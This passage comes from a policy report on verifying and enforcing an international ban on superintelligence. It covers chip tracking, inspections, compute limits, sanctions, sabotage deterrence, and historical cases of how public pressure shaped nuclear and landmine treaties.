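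Breakout time depends on how many chips a cheater has and how much compute the capability needs. Nobody knows how much compute superintelligence needs. The table below assumes, for illustration, that the capability takes 10²⁶ operations today and that better methods later reduce this. It also assumes that each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, roughly what Scher and colleagues assume for an H100. The last column gives their rough judgement of how easily investigators could find a site of each size.

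| Chips at one site | Time for 10²⁶ operations | Time for 10²⁵ | Time for 10²⁴ | Finding the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 12 days | 28 hours | 3 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | 4 months | 12 days | 28 hours | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 3 years | 4 months | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 32 years | 3 years | 4 months | Difficult |

As long as the capability takes 10²⁶ operations to build, a site small enough to escape notice would need years to build it. If the requirement falls to 10²⁴, a thousand chips could complete the computation in 12 days. A real project would take longer than the table suggests because it would need experiments and would probably have some failures, though a state might do much of that work before it started cheating.

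A state could also cheat openly, using the chips it had declared. A million chips working together could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 28 hours, so other countries might not have time to respond even if they noticed immediately.

### Why inspectors would follow the chips

Most proposals focus on chips because they are easier to count than ideas or software. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) favour tracking chips over relying on a search for secret data centres, because chips come from a handful of factories while secret sites may be hard to find. They also point out that improving methods let several data centres train one model together.

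Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide detection into tracking new chips, finding existing ones and checking what known ones are doing. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as dangerous AI comes to need less compute. Inspectors can follow a new chip from the factory and cut the power to a data centre they know about, but they have no list of hidden chips.

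New chips are therefore the best place to start. Few companies make the processors, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory that AI chips need. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, inspectors would follow each chip through testing, packaging and sale to a registered data centre. Any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think such a system is technically feasible today, partly because nobody could secretly build a factory for frontier AI chips. Chipmakers would have to reveal who their customers are, but not what those customers do with the chips. Foreign inspectors could also check a sample of the sales records instead of reading them all.

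Chips already sold are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Many of the missing chips may belong to small, harmless owners, but 100,000 in one place would be enough for the top row of the table. Barnett adds that governments expecting a ban may stockpile chips before it starts.

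### Looking for data centres

A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts of electricity around the clock and needs large cooling equipment. Satellites can reliably find data centres of at least this size, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, and using them does not require the other country's permission. Electricity records can help too, but factories and cryptocurrency miners also use a lot of power, so inspectors can use high readings only to decide where to look.

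These methods are ready now. They reveal few secrets because satellite images show only the outside of a building, but for the same reason they can't show what the chips inside are doing. Sites with fewer than 10,000 chips are much harder to detect. If a government deliberately hides a site, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that even one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips would go undetected, though they think the upper end of that range would be difficult to conceal. They take the 10,000-chip figure from a single public study, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

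### Inspectors and monitoring devices

Inspectors could start work almost immediately. They could count the chips in a declared data centre, install cameras and return to check that no chips were missing. The IAEA already does similar work at nuclear sites, with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, they could insist that the owner switch them off, but that would stop harmless uses too.

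The draft treaty would also allow up to 20 surprise inspections a year in each country. A country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the governing council's decision. But a government that first used the draft's complaints procedure might wait five days for an explanation, so six days could pass before inspectors entered. Six days is half the breakout time for a country with 100,000 chips if the capability requires 10²⁶ operations.

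Foreign inspectors could learn about a company's models or a country's military work. The same conflict between transparency and security made earlier arms control difficult. The draft would allow more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors at sensitive sites, but those are the sites a rival would worry about most.

Ideally, monitoring equipment would confirm that a data centre's declarations are true without showing anyone its models or data. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification, three of which use technology. Security features built into chips could record what the chips do. Separate devices could intercept the data that passes between chips. Sensors could measure power use while inspectors rerun a sample of the declared work on computers that both sides trust.

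None of the three can yet withstand a determined government. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around them until researchers make substantial progress, and many of the devices do not exist yet. Chips with built-in monitoring could eventually give the most precise answers, but each country would have to trust that the manufacturer had not added a backdoor. External devices could fit onto existing chips, and Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in under two years.

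A cruder method is to slow the connections between groups of chips. Training requires chips to exchange much more data than answering users' questions does, so a data centre with slow connections could run existing models but could not efficiently train a large new one. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to any code. Scher and Thiergart consider this especially promising, and it would need only small changes to existing technology.

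Whatever method they use, inspectors have to account for nearly all of a data centre's work. In 30 days, 10,000 chips can perform about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations. If inspectors could verify 95% of that, the remaining 5% would be 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations, enough for a training run above the draft treaty's limit. To rule out such a run over a year, they could leave only about 0.3% of the work unverified.

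### People who know

The other three layers that Baker and colleagues describe are whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. They need little new technology, so governments could use them soon, and they can uncover sites that inspectors do not know about. The draft treaty would protect people who report violations and offer them and their families asylum. How well this would work is hard to predict because it depends on how many people know about a secret project and how loyal they are.

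Suppose each person in a secret project has a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one person reports it that year is 92% with 500 people, but only 22% with 50. AI that can do more of the research would therefore make secrets easier to keep, because fewer people would have to know. But people may not act independently. The Soviet biological weapons programme hid its scale for years despite its huge staff.

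Whistleblowers and spies may reveal legitimate secrets as well as violations. Whistleblower programmes can limit this by accepting only certain kinds of report, in private. Spying has no such limits, and a government may be unable to show others its evidence from a spy without exposing the source.

Combining the layers would help a lot if they failed independently. Three checks that each had a 60% chance of catching a cheat in time would together have a 94% chance. But a competent government would try to defeat all of them at once, so the true figure would probably be lower. Scher and Thiergart think verification is likely feasible even if countries need it very soon, because physical access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. A treaty signed soon would therefore be more intrusive than one signed after several years of work on better devices.

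### Where to set the limit

Inspectors also need a limit to check. Scher and colleagues chose to limit compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. They describe the specific limits they propose as best guesses.

The proposed limit of 10²⁴ operations per training run is about a third of what DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Its proposers expect models below this limit to be safe with 2025 methods, and want to leave some room for those methods to improve. Runs above 10²² operations would need approval. The 16 H100s that anyone could keep without monitoring would take about a week to reach that threshold, so a hobbyist would be unlikely to break the rules by accident. Someone trying to break the ban with the same chips would need about two years.

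The separate limit of 10²³ operations on further training applies to models that are already too large. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations, and had published the weights of many of them. A treaty could not recall those models, but it could stop people from using large amounts of compute to improve them.

Other proposals allow much more. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which cap training at limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. A higher limit would allow more useful AI and affect fewer companies, but would leave less room for error if dangerous capabilities turned out to need less compute than expected.

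### How better methods wear the limit away

A fixed limit protects less as developers learn to do more with the same compute. If a capability needs 10²⁶ operations today and that requirement falls by a factor of f each year, the requirement will reach 10²⁴ after log(100) ÷ log(f) years. With the factor of three that Scher and colleagues used, this takes about 4.2 years.

Newer estimates are mostly higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, gives a best guess that the computation needed for a given capability falls tenfold each year, with an 80% chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50. At the tenfold rate, a requirement of 10²⁶ operations would fall to the limit in two years. The author acknowledges that his best guess could easily change.

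| Yearly reduction in compute needed | Years from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ | Years from 10²⁶ to 10²² |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times (Epoch AI, low end) | 6.6 | 13.3 |
| 3 times (Scher and colleagues) | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 10 times (Epoch AI, best guess) | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 50 times (Epoch AI, high end) | 1.2 | 2.4 |

Other estimates vary just as widely. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) puts the factor at about 3.5, using the length of tasks that AI can complete. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for newer models that matched older ones with less compute, and found that the compute needed fell by a factor of between 2 and 400 a year. The median was about ten, but the paper calls this method quite unreliable. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* reports a factor of 16 or 60, depending on how one combines the data, and forecasts about 20 over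 the following year.

These figures may exaggerate how quickly a treaty's limit would erode. They mostly measure how fast developers match what an existing model can do, and one way to do that is to train a small model on a better model's answers. Developers could not build the first superintelligence this way, because no superintelligent model would exist to supply the answers.

A limit on compute might also slow the improvement of methods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations that save more compute in larger training runs. If companies could not train larger models, they would gain less from such innovations. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* adds that researchers needed large amounts of compute to develop and test the biggest advances. But the evidence is thin. *On the Origin of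 Algorithmic Progress in AI* draws conclusions about training runs roughly 100,000 times larger than its experiments, and it leaves out improvements in training data, which may matter more.

The parties could respond by lowering the limit. In an emergency, the draft treaty would let the head of its technical body do so immediately for 30 days, after which the governing council would have to agree. Lowering the limit would work for a while, but each reduction would bring more companies and universities under the ban and require inspectors to find smaller sites. At Epoch AI's best guess, the example capability would need only 10²² operations after four years, which 16 chips in an office could perform in a week.

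### Restricting research

The other response is to slow the improvement of methods directly. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. The draft by Scher and colleagues would restrict research on better training methods, better chips, and training a model across scattered sites. Countries would have to ban funding, publishing or even teaching the prohibited parts. Research on particular uses of AI would remain legal.

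Governments and scientists have restricted research before, mostly in narrower fields. Since 1946, American law has treated information about designing nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even someone who has never worked for the government. In 1979, the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether this violated freedom of speech. Biologists meeting at Asilomar in California in 1975 voluntarily ruled out some experiments with recombinant DNA. But few people outside a weapons laboratory need to know how to build a hydrogen bomb, while a better way to train a neural network could help a hospital as well as a superintelligence project.

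Verification would be difficult too. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and that perhaps only hundreds are critical to frontier development, so governments might be able to monitor many of them. But about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and a good idea can come from someone no government is monitoring. Countries may refuse to let foreigners question scientists in secret state programmes. If AI systems can do the research themselves, monitoring human researchers will reveal much less.

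In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argues more generally against trying to stop the spread of AI. Because each capability quickly becomes cheaper, governments would need increasingly intrusive controls to stop people from getting it. If training costs fell tenfold each year, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $100,000 in three years. Toner would instead use the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability to prepare, for example by strengthening defences against cyberattacks and disease outbreaks.

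Toner's argument is strong for dangers that society can prepare for. It applies less well to a superintelligence that escapes human control, because the first one could cause a catastrophe even if the technology never spread. Scher and colleagues also doubt that defences would always be ready in time, since an attack with a new biological weapon may be much cheaper than protecting everyone against it. Still, Toner's point about intrusive controls also applies to their treaty. If the limit keeps falling, governments will have to monitor ordinary computers, restrict more research or accept that the ban will eventually fail.

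### Penalties short of force

Once inspectors find a violation, other countries have to stop it. Under the draft treaty, they could demand more monitoring or require the violator to give up chips. They could then impose sanctions and visa bans or appeal to the UN Security Council. These penalties would be most useful against a country still acquiring what it needed to build the dangerous capability. A country that already had 100,000 suitable chips might need only weeks to build it, and sanctions can take much longer to work. The UN first imposed them on Iran over its nuclear programme in 2006, and Iran did not accept strict limits until 2015.

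Refusing to sell chips has a similar weakness. It is a good way to keep most countries far from breakout, because it could prevent a non-party from building a large data centre. It would also gradually weaken a country that already had one, since AI chips usually last only a few years. But it would do little to stop a country already close to breakout, which could go on using its existing chips in the meantime.

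The United States and China would be the hardest to punish. Either could block a finding against itself in the draft treaty's council. The draft partly addresses this by letting any party act on credible evidence and having the council review the action afterwards. In practice, the two countries would have to deter each other.

### Sabotage and force

As a last resort, the draft treaty allows parties to sabotage a project through cyberattacks, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. They would have to use no more force than necessary, explain their actions publicly and stop once the danger was over. The other parties, including the target if it had joined, would promise not to treat such an attack as an act of aggression. A nuclear power seems unlikely to keep that promise while another country is bombing its territory.

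Attacks on nuclear programmes have mostly delayed them. Stuxnet, a computer worm that the United States and Israel reportedly created, destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges but did not end the programme. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq expanded its secret effort to build a bomb. The 2025 strikes on Iran left other countries knowing less about what remained of its programme. An attack on an AI project could likewise delay it and leave other countries knowing less about what remained.

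Even without a treaty, the threat of sabotage might prevent a race. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, made this argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They predict that a state that saw a rival trying to dominate the world through AI would sabotage the attempt, first with spying and covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, with strikes on data centres. Because they think data centres are easy to damage, they expect each state to foresee such sabotage and hold back. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. To make it more stable, they want states to explain how they would escalate and to build data centres away from cities.

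In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND criticised the comparison between sabotage and nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, and it can wait because enough of its weapons would survive. Sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds, so a state that waits for better evidence may lose its chance. Each side therefore has a reason to strike early, which could make a crisis more dangerous.

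David Abecassis, who co-wrote MIRI's draft treaty, argued in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the original MAIM proposal does not meet the conditions for stable deterrence. Rivals need to know which activities would provoke sabotage and be able to see those activities in time. "A bid for dominance" is too vague, since a company training its next commercial model might look much the same as a state trying to take over the world. The draft treaty would give both sides numerical limits and inspectors. It would also gather chips into known buildings, partly to make them easier to disable.

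In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubted that the threat of sabotage would be reliable. Everyone can recognise a nuclear attack, but AI may advance gradually and largely out of sight. A cyberattack might fail, and a state could protect its project by spreading it across several sites or keeping copies of its work. A government that expected to recover quickly from sabotage would have less reason to fear it.

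Supporters of MAIM can reply that the threat of sabotage can deter a country even if the sabotage might fail. In the two-country example with C = 50, a penalty greater than 8 makes refraining the best choice whatever the rival does, so a 50% chance of a penalty greater than 16 would be enough. But the threat works only if the builder believes its rival would notice the project and dare to attack it. A leader who expected to win within weeks and end the rivalry for good might take the risk.

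False alarms are another danger. Suppose a rival makes a secret bid for superintelligence in one year out of 20, and intelligence agencies raise an alarm in 90% of those years and, by mistake, in 10% of the others. Only about 32% of their alarms would then be real. A government could reasonably demand an inspection on that evidence. But if it attacked after every alarm, about two out of three attacks would be on a country that was not making such a bid.

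Such an attack could lead to nuclear war between the United States and China. Rendall and colleagues point out that a country might not know how badly secret cyberattacks had damaged its forces, so both sides might enter a war expecting to win. Some analysts also fear that superintelligence could find a rival's missile submarines or shield its owner from nuclear missiles. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would probably defeat such attempts. Even so, a government that believed it was about to lose its nuclear deterrent might be tempted to use force while it still could.

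### Giving milder penalties time to work

A treaty could reduce the need for force by making breakout slower. If the connections between chips were slow, a state would have to rewire its data centres before it could train a large model, and inspectors might notice. The draft treaty would also let the council limit how many new AI chips the world makes each year.

The most drastic option is to destroy existing chips and close the factories that make them. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might then take a decade or more to build what it needed, which would leave time for sanctions and negotiation. They rejected this option because it would also deprive people of the AI they use today, and because they think strong inspections and a willingness to enforce the rules would be enough. If governments doubt the inspections or the willingness to enforce, they will have to accept fewer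 chips or a greater risk that a cheating country finishes before it can be stopped.

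## How did public pressure turn past bans into law?

A leader who wants an arms treaty has to satisfy both the other government and the people at home who can block the deal. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, called this a two-level game. He defined a country's win-set as all the agreements that would get enough support at home, so two governments can conclude a treaty only if their win-sets overlap. "Enough support" can mean two thirds of the US Senate, or the consent of an army, a ministry or the trade unions.

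### Bargaining abroad and winning at home

A small win-set makes agreement less likely, but it can help a negotiator get better terms. During the Panama Canal talks, the US secretary of state warned the Panamanians several times that at least 67 senators would have to accept the treaty. A small win-set also makes a leader's promises less believable. When a leader sincerely agrees to a deal but can't get it approved, Putnam calls this involuntary defection, and he thinks fear of it can ruin a deal just as fear of cheating can.

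If a government is 95% sure that a rival president is sincere but gives the rival's legislature only a 70% chance of approving the treaty, it can be only about 67% sure that the rival will show restraint. That is well below the 87.5% it needs in the example with C = 100. A joint-start clause would remove the danger of stopping alone, but the governments could still spend years on a treaty that one legislature then rejects.

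International negotiations can also make new policies possible at home. At a summit in Bonn in 1978, West Germany promised to stimulate its economy and the United States promised to let its oil prices rise to world levels. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt publicly resisted the stimulus but privately wanted it, and the summit helped him overcome resistance from his finance ministry. In each country, a minority of officials already favoured what the other governments were demanding, and Putnam concluded that neither this minority nor the foreign pressure would have been enough alone. Officials who privately want limits on AI could similarly use a rival country's offer to win the argument inside their own government.

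Graham (1989), in *The Politics of Failure*, objected that Putnam's theory leaves out how an issue gets leaders' attention and whether anyone carries out the agreement. Graham compared more than 500 American opinion surveys with government decisions on nuclear arms control. In the early cases, public opinion mattered more in starting talks and in ratification than during the bargaining. He also proposed rough thresholds. Support below 50% rarely influences leaders, support of 60–69% can prevail over powerful government agencies, and support of 70–79% deters opponents from resisting. Above 80%, he thought, public opinion overcomes all opposition.

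### The Partial Test Ban Treaty (1963)

In 1954, an American hydrogen bomb tested in the Pacific exploded with the force of 15 million tons of TNT, almost twice what the testers expected. Radioactive fallout reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, and one of them died. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003). The US Atomic Energy Commission denied that the tests harmed anyone's health, although its own studies raised doubts. A government study in 2001 tentatively concluded that fallout may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States.

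Strontium-90, an ingredient of fallout, behaves like calcium in the body, and it passed from grass to cows' milk and then into children's growing teeth. In 1958, scientists and other residents of St. Louis began collecting baby teeth to measure it, eventually gathering more than 300,000. In 1963 they announced that children's uptake of strontium-90 had risen thirty-fold since 1951, according to the Missouri Encyclopedia. Eric Reiss, a physician at Washington University, presented the results to the Senate in support of the treaty, according to *Incisors in the heartland* in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

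Campaigners had been demanding an end to nuclear testing for years. The magazine editor Norman Cousins helped found the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE), which introduced itself with newspaper advertisements in 1957. In 1961, about 50,000 women marched in 60 American cities under the name Women Strike for Peace. According to Wittner's *Looking Back*, Cousins also carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev and drafted part of the June 1963 speech that Kennedy used to revive the test ban talks.

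Kennedy and Khrushchev could not agree on a complete nuclear test ban because no version could win enough support in both countries. Western experts thought they could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake without visiting the site, and conservative senators insisted on strict inspections. Kennedy was willing to consider as few as five or six visits a year, but Khrushchev would accept no more than three. A ban that left out underground tests needed no inspectors, so both leaders could win support for it at home. Negotiators agreed on the text in July 1963, less than two weeks after talks began in Moscow.

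Kennedy spoke of "children and grandchildren with cancer in their bones" when he announced the agreement on television. PeaceVoice's *Baby teeth collected six decades ago will reveal the damage* connects this line with the tooth study. The Senate approved the treaty on September 24 by 80 votes to 19. According to History News Network's *The Anniversary the Media--and President Bush--Ignored*, Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, later gave SANE, Women Strike for Peace and the chemist Linus Pauling most of the credit for pushing the president towards the treaty.

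Polls from the time suggest that fallout worried a committed minority more than it worried the majority. Harris (1963), in *Test-Ban Pact Has Cautious Support Of 73% of Americans, Poll Shows*, found that 17% opposed a test ban, but only 10% of the public gave reducing fallout as their reason for supporting one, about the same as the 11% who wanted to reduce the risk of atomic war. Graham likewise found that only 10% to 20% were worried enough about fallout to name it as their reason for opposing tests or supporting a ban. These figures may understate fallout's influence, since some of the 16% who told Harris that they simply wanted to end the tests may have had it in mind. The ban probably needed both a minority frightened enough to campaign for years and a much larger group willing to go along.

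The majority's position was much like that of a player in an assurance game. While 73% wanted a joint ban, 82% approved of Kennedy's decision to resume American tests after the Soviet Union resumed its own in 1961. Graham found the same pattern throughout the period and thinks campaigners misread it. Adlai Stevenson, the Democratic candidate for president in 1956, called for a halt to large hydrogen bomb tests without making clear that the Soviets would have to stop too, and voters rejected the idea. Graham argues that activists hid how popular a joint ban was by continuing to press for a halt without a treaty. Kennedy learned of its popularity only after he had decided to settle for a partial ban.

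The public was mostly on Kennedy's side before the Moscow test ban talks began. Four days after the negotiators finished, officials predicted at least 80 votes in the Senate, as NZPA-Reuter's *Test Ban Treaty* reported. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* still credits Kennedy, who did campaign hard, with winning over "a fearful public and a divided Senate". The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, were a more serious obstacle than either. According to Burr and Montford, their opposition would have doomed the treaty. The Chiefs supported it on condition that the United States kept up a vigorous programme of underground tests and stayed ready to resume tests in the atmosphere.

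The treaty left the arms race largely alone, and the United States carried out more nuclear tests in the ten years after it than in the ten years before. An essay in The New York Review of Books calls the result "a bonanza for the military and its industrial allies". PeaceVoice's *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a Nuclear Weapons-Free World* points out that children absorbed much less of the strontium that had been found in their teeth, but much of the public pressure to end all testing disappeared along with the fallout.

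### The nuclear freeze and the INF Treaty (1987)

The next big American campaign avoided Stevenson's mistake. In 1980, the arms researcher Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. In polls, around 70% of Americans supported this "freeze". In June 1982, up to a million people marched for disarmament in New York. That autumn, voters approved the freeze in nine of the ten states that held referendums on it.

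The nuclear freeze never became law. The House of Representatives passed a non-binding resolution by 278 votes to 149 in May 1983, but the Senate set a similar one aside. President Ronald Reagan opposed the freeze, and in 1984 he won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who supported it. Many voters evidently liked the idea but didn't choose a president based on it.

Protesters in Western Europe had a more specific target, the 572 American missiles that NATO planned to station there from 1983. NATO had adopted the plan in 1979 in response to new Soviet SS-20 missiles, and would carry it out unless negotiations made the American missiles unnecessary. Millions demonstrated against having these weapons near their homes. In November 1981, Reagan offered to cancel the deployment if the Soviet Union scrapped its own missiles of this kind. Some of his advisers expected Moscow to refuse and hoped the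 offer would calm the protests. Moscow refused. In November 1983, the West German parliament approved the deployment, the first missiles arrived, and the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks.

Four years later, Mikhail Gorbachev accepted a deal very close to Reagan's original offer. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 banned all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Senate approved it by 93 votes to 5, and by 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

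Reagan's admirers say the treaty vindicated him rather than the protesters, who had tried to stop the American missile deployment that gave Moscow a reason to bargain. As long as Soviet leaders thought Western protests might keep those missiles out, they had little reason to give up their own. Supporters of the protests reply that without pressure from European voters, Reagan would not have started talks so early or offered to remove every missile. Having made the offer, he could hardly withdraw it when Gorbachev accepted. Gorbachev wrote in 1987 that he had incorporated the demands of doctors, scientists and antiwar groups into his thinking, though he also had reason to flatter them.

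Both sides have trouble explaining why the agreement came in 1987 without mentioning Gorbachev, who wanted to spend less on weapons and improve relations with the West. The protests probably helped produce the offer, and the deployment made it more valuable to Moscow, but it took a new Soviet leader to accept it.

Later leaders abandoned the INF Treaty without facing a comparable movement. The United States accused Russia of testing and deploying a forbidden missile, which Russia denied. American officials also complained that China had never joined and could build such missiles without limit. The United States left in August 2019. In practice, recent presidents have left treaties without asking the Senate, so the 93 Senate votes for the treaty in 1988 did not protect it.

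### The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (1999)

President Bill Clinton signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests in 1996 and sent it to the Senate the next year. Jesse Helms, the Republican who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, refused to hold hearings on it. Democrats publicly demanded a vote, and at the end of September 1999 the Republican leader, Trent Lott, suddenly offered them one within two weeks. His colleagues had been quietly recruiting opponents of the treaty for months. Clinton realised that he would lose and asked for a delay, but a group of Republicans blocked it. On October 13, 48 senators, including only four Republicans, voted for the treaty and 51 voted against, which left it 19 votes short of the required two-thirds.

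Polls that year had found about 80% of Americans in favour, and Graham expected public opinion at that level to overwhelm any opposition. His thresholds seem to assume that people pay attention. Pew Research Center's *Senate Test Ban Vote Little Noticed, Less Understood* (1999) found that half the public had not noticed the Senate's decision, and only one person in ten had heard a lot about the arguments. A senator who voted no had little reason to fear these voters at the next election.

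The two-thirds rule also means that 34 senators can defeat any treaty. The 17 least populous states elect that many, though they have about 7% of the country's people. Those senators rarely vote together, but a treaty can fail even when most of the country supports it.

The experts were less united than in 1963. Opponents argued that other countries could hide small tests, and that the United States might one day need to test its ageing warheads to be sure they worked. The directors of the American weapons laboratories could not fully reassure the Senate that such tests would never be needed. Supporters also could not point to a harm as alarming as strontium in milk, because the nuclear powers had long since moved their tests underground or stopped them.

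Opponents of testing had already achieved more with an ordinary law. In 1992, Congress halted American tests for nine months, which required only a simple majority in each house and the president's signature. Clinton extended the halt, and the United States kept to it for decades after the Senate rejected the treaty. But such a halt binds no other country, and a later government can end it much more easily than it could break a treaty in force.

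### The landmine treaty (1997)

Antipersonnel landmines explode when someone steps on them, often years after a war has ended. In the 1990s, aid groups estimated that mines killed or injured about 26,000 people a year, most of them civilians. In 1992, six organisations that treated victims, cleared mines or documented abuses started the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. They showed governments and journalists people who had lost legs while farming or fetching water. In January 1997, Diana, Princess of Wales, walked through a partly cleared minefield in Angola in front of television cameras.

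Arms talks in Geneva worked by consensus, so any military power could block a ban on antipersonnel mines. In October 1996, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised other governments by inviting those that wanted a complete ban to return to Ottawa and sign one within 14 months. The United States joined the negotiations late and asked for exceptions, including one for the mines that helped defend South Korea. The others refused, and President Clinton did not sign. In December 1997, 122 states signed a treaty that bans developing, producing, stockpiling and using antipersonnel mines. It entered into force in March 1999.

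The campaign achieved a complete ban on antipersonnel mines by accepting that some countries would not join. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan stayed out. Even so, members destroyed more than 55 million stored mines, most countries that had made mines stopped, and recorded casualties fell below 4,000 a year by 2013. The American armed forces also largely stopped using antipersonnel mines, although they had kept the right to use them.

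A ban on superintelligence among willing states would probably achieve much less than the ban on landmines did. A mine mainly endangers people near where it is laid, so every country that gives up mines makes some people safer, whatever the others do. Giving up a superintelligence that could endanger the whole world might not make anyone safer if another country built one.

Some members of the landmine treaty have since concluded that they can't safely give up mines while a country next to them has not. Russia has used mines on a huge scale in Ukraine since 2022. In 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all of which border Russia or its ally Belarus, decided to leave the treaty. Finland's parliament voted for withdrawal by 157 to 18, and Lithuania's by 107 to none. All five departures had taken effect by the end of February 2026. Ukraine also announced that it was leaving,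 though under the treaty a state that is fighting a war cannot complete its withdrawal until the war ends. Elected politicians had joined the ban when mines seemed mainly a danger to civilians abroad, but by the time they left, their own voters feared an invasion.

### Pressure without competitive elections

Putnam stressed that ratification need not be democratic. In 1930, the Japanese armed forces had a special say over a treaty limiting navies. Khrushchev had no opposition party, but he too had to win support at home. His armed forces pressed him to end the pause in testing, which he did in 1961. In the winter of 1962–63, he persuaded the rest of the Soviet leadership to accept two or three inspections a year, believing that Kennedy would agree. Wittner writes that Khrushchev felt betrayed when the Americans asked for more.

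Soviet citizens could not organise a tooth survey or march against fallout, so the pressure had to come from insiders. Andrei Sakharov, who was still designing hydrogen bombs, estimated in 1958 that fallout from even a "clean" one-megaton explosion would eventually kill 6,600 people. In 1961 he urged Khrushchev not to resume testing, and Khrushchev told him to leave politics to the politicians. In 1962, according to his memoirs, Sakharov recommended to the minister responsible for nuclear weapons a ban that exempted underground tests. His influence is hard to judge because the Americans had already proposed the same thing. Khrushchev also had his own reasons to sign the treaty, including the chance to isolate China, with which he was quarrelling.

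In the early 1980s, the official Soviet peace movement campaigned against American missiles but not Soviet ones. When a few Muscovites founded an independent peace group in 1982, the authorities harassed its members and confined one of its founders to a psychiatric hospital. The Soviet government therefore faced almost none of the protest that millions of people directed at Western governments.

Gorbachev was more willing to listen to outsiders. He stopped Soviet nuclear tests for a year and a half from August 1985, partly on the advice of scientists who worked with Western colleagues. In 1986, he let a private American environmental group set up earthquake sensors near the main Soviet test site, at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. His predecessors had treated such access as spying. But he resumed testing in 1987 because the United States had not stopped.

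Public protest forced the Soviet Union to stop nuclear testing at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan. In February 1989, radioactive gas leaked from underground tests there. The Kazakh poet Olzhas Suleimenov, who was running in the Soviet Union's first partly competitive elections, put aside his prepared speech on television and called for a protest. The movement he started collected more than a million signatures. The government cancelled most of the tests planned there for 1989 and carried out the site's last test that October. Kazakhstan's leader closed the site in August 1991.

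People in Kazakhstan, like those in St. Louis, mobilised over radiation that threatened their own families, but they could do so only because their government had begun to tolerate protest. Under a government that did not tolerate it, a campaign for an AI ban would have to depend on scientists and officials with access to the leadership, and foreigners would find it hard to see whether they were persuading the leaders. Public protest could therefore push the US government towards a treaty while doing little to influence the Chinese government or to show Americans what China would do.

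## What would it take to make an AI ban law today?

The United States could ban superintelligence through a treaty, another kind of international agreement or an ordinary law. Each requires a different vote in Congress. Whichever route it chose, Congress would probably have to pass a law before anyone could go to prison for building a forbidden system.

### The legal routes in the United States

A treaty needs the votes of two thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all 100 vote. The Senate can attach conditions, and the president can still decide not to ratify.

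Congress can also approve an international agreement the way it passes a law, by a majority in each house. It did this in 1972 with the first SALT agreement, which froze the number of American and Soviet missile launchers for five years. In the Senate, however, 41 senators can usually stop a bill from reaching a vote, so supporters would need 60 votes unless Congress first adopted a procedure that guarantees a vote, as it has for trade agreements. The nuclear test ban got 48 votes in 1999, so it would have failed by either route.

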